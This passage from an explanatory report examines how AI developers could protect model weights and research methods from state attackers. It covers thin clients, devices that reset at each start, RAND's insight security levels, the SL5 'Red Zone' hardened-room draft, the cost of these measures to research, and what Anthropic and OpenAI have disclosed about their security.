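Measuring everything is practical only if the list of approved software is short and changes slowly. A developer's ordinary laptop would constantly fail the check, because every program she compiles has a new hash. CloudClient's approach suits thin clients particularly well because she compiles her code on the remote machine, and the thin client needs little more than an operating system and the connection software.

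CloudClient would make it much harder for an attacker to add a program to the device. It would probably do less against an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program and works entirely in that program's memory, because there may be no new file to measure.

Dedicated thin client devices can be vulnerable too. NCC Group's *Thin Clients* reports that security tests of several popular devices found a number of vulnerabilities common to them. Becrypt's *High Assurance Whitepaper* (2023) says that attacking such devices takes more specialist work than attacking ordinary desktops, but that outsiders have examined the code of many of them far less and a compromise may be much harder to detect. Becrypt sells a competing product, but its warning is consistent with NCC Group's results. A buyer should ask how long the manufacturer will supply security updates and whether the device supports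 attestation.

### Devices that reset at each start

Some devices start from a read-only copy of their software and discard all changes when they shut down. An implant therefore does not survive a restart unless it is in the firmware or the attacker has altered the read-only copy. Shutting down also removes old screen images and page files that could otherwise remain on the disk.

An attacker who breaks into an ordinary laptop once may be able to stay for a year. If the device resets every night, the attacker has to break in again each working day, or about 240 times a year. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of noticing each break-in, and the chances are independent. The probability that it notices at least one is then:

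- 2% for the single break-in on the ordinary laptop
- 33% for 20 break-ins in a month
- more than 99% for 240 break-ins in a year

In practice the chances of detection are not independent, because a method that goes unnoticed on Monday will probably go unnoticed on Tuesday too. Repeated attacks still give the company more opportunities to detect them, and each attack risks exposing a flaw that the attacker may have paid a lot for.

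A reset does not stop an attacker from compromising the device during a session. An implant installed at 10:00 keeps its access until the researcher shuts the device down, and one afternoon may be enough to steal a training method.

The company also has to make sure the device resets. Closing the lid usually puts a laptop to sleep, which leaves an implant in memory untouched, so the company should force a full restart every night. It should also avoid restoring browser extensions and personal settings at each login, because a malicious extension could return with them.

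### RAND's rules on devices and locations

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tighten their rules, first on devices and then on places, as the expected attacker becomes more capable. The table applies their insight security levels to the researcher when she works from home on her company laptop.

| Level | Attacker | Device | Location | Researcher at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Company-managed only, with limits on screen capture | No fixed-location rule yet | Can connect |
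| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Stricter device rules and regular hardware replacement | Approved, fixed office locations only | Cannot connect |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | All earlier rules | Secured company premises only | Cannot connect |

At ISL3, staff may not use their own devices for this work, even through a remote desktop. This rule would have covered the home computer in the LastPass case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend that the company periodically examine its most sensitive devices, including their firmware, and in some cases take them apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers.

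ISL3 also separates work on algorithmic insights from general web browsing, but the company can use a separate browser profile, a virtual environment or a dedicated device. These options differ greatly in strength. An implant with the permissions of the user's account can usually read both browser profiles, so a company worried about state attackers should choose the dedicated device.

At ISL4, staff can work remotely only from a small set of offices that meet the company's rules for physical security, connections and monitoring. They can't connect from a hotel or a shared workspace, even if the virtual private network works there. Fixed offices make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a device or look over someone's shoulder. But malware that arrives by email works just as well in an approved office, so staff also need a clean device.

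At ISL5, the ban on remote work also covers any system that can administer algorithmic insights, and staff may have to live at or next to the site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present these levels as a rough guide, not a compliance checklist, and accept that a company may protect its weights to a higher level than its ideas. A company could therefore protect its weights to level 4 but keep its research methods at ISL2 and let researchers go on working from home, accepting that a state service could probably steal the methods.

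### The SL5 hardened room

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area based on US government rules for handling intelligence. This includes thin clients that can reach the information, even if they store nothing.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that limits sound and blocks radio signals. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them. All equipment is connected by cable, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

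The draft does not require researchers to work next to the data centre. A company could build a Red Zone in its San Francisco office and link it to a distant data centre through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Researchers could then use thin clients there much as they do now. ISL5 has a similar effect, since it bans remote work but allows work from secured company premises.

The room also limits what an implant can do with its recordings. The SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, so an implant on the researcher's terminal can't upload recordings of her screen to the attacker. The attacker needs a person to carry the data out, or a hidden signal that gets through the shielding. The draft's cap on outgoing data protects the weights but would let short texts through, so protecting those depends on the room and the isolated network.

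Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can be secure enough against states and whether a company's certification of its own rooms provides meaningful assurance. How much of the government standard a company needs also depends on whether it is protecting only weights and cryptographic keys, or its algorithms too.

Both reports therefore rule out laptops at home for companies defending against top-priority state operations. Neither rules out thin clients, which a company can still use to keep files in the data centre, provided it also controls the device and the room.

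### The cost to research

The best argument against these rules is that they could slow research enough for a company to lose the lead they are meant to protect. If controlled rooms made 200 researchers 10% less productive, the loss would be equivalent to 20 researchers. The company might also lose people who refuse to work that way. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that strict government-style compartments would reduce productivity prohibitively and that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that strong measures were expensive but necessary against states, and disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost in particular companies. These objections are a good reason not to put every employee in a windowless room, but a weaker argument against clean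 workstations, which cost little compared with a researcher's salary, or against using controlled rooms for the few projects whose theft would do the most harm. Controlled rooms take years to plan and build, so a company that may need them later has to start before it is sure.

### What AI developers have published

In a 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for more capable models, Anthropic lists security measures including control over the software on staff devices, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic describes these measures as protecting model weights from non-state attackers, so the report is not evidence that it can keep state attackers out of a researcher's session. An outsider also can't tell from the phrase "endpoint software control" whether researchers can connect from home or whether the company checks their laptops through attestation.

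Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* says the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers how it protects model weights. A company can protect its weights well and still let an ordinary laptop display its research, so a policy on weights doesn't settle which devices staff may use.

Anthropic's *Team Pillars* is more specific about development. It appears to be a guide for people applying to the company's security team, although it is not on Anthropic's website. It describes a goal of secure development environments that feed into verified builds, which then run on attested infrastructure. Meeting that goal would help the company establish what software is running in production, but attesting servers does not show that the researcher's laptop is clean.

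Thiergart said in May 2025 that AI companies had not publicly stated which of RAND's security levels they had reached. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said model weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. These are informal estimates from someone who works with the companies, and they are 18 months old.

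Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but it states that the people thanked in it don't necessarily endorse all of its contents. Their involvement therefore doesn't show that either company follows the Red Zone rule.

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A company that moves its researchers from home to the office also has to search the office for listening devices, because a clean workstation won't protect a training method that researchers discuss in a bugged room.
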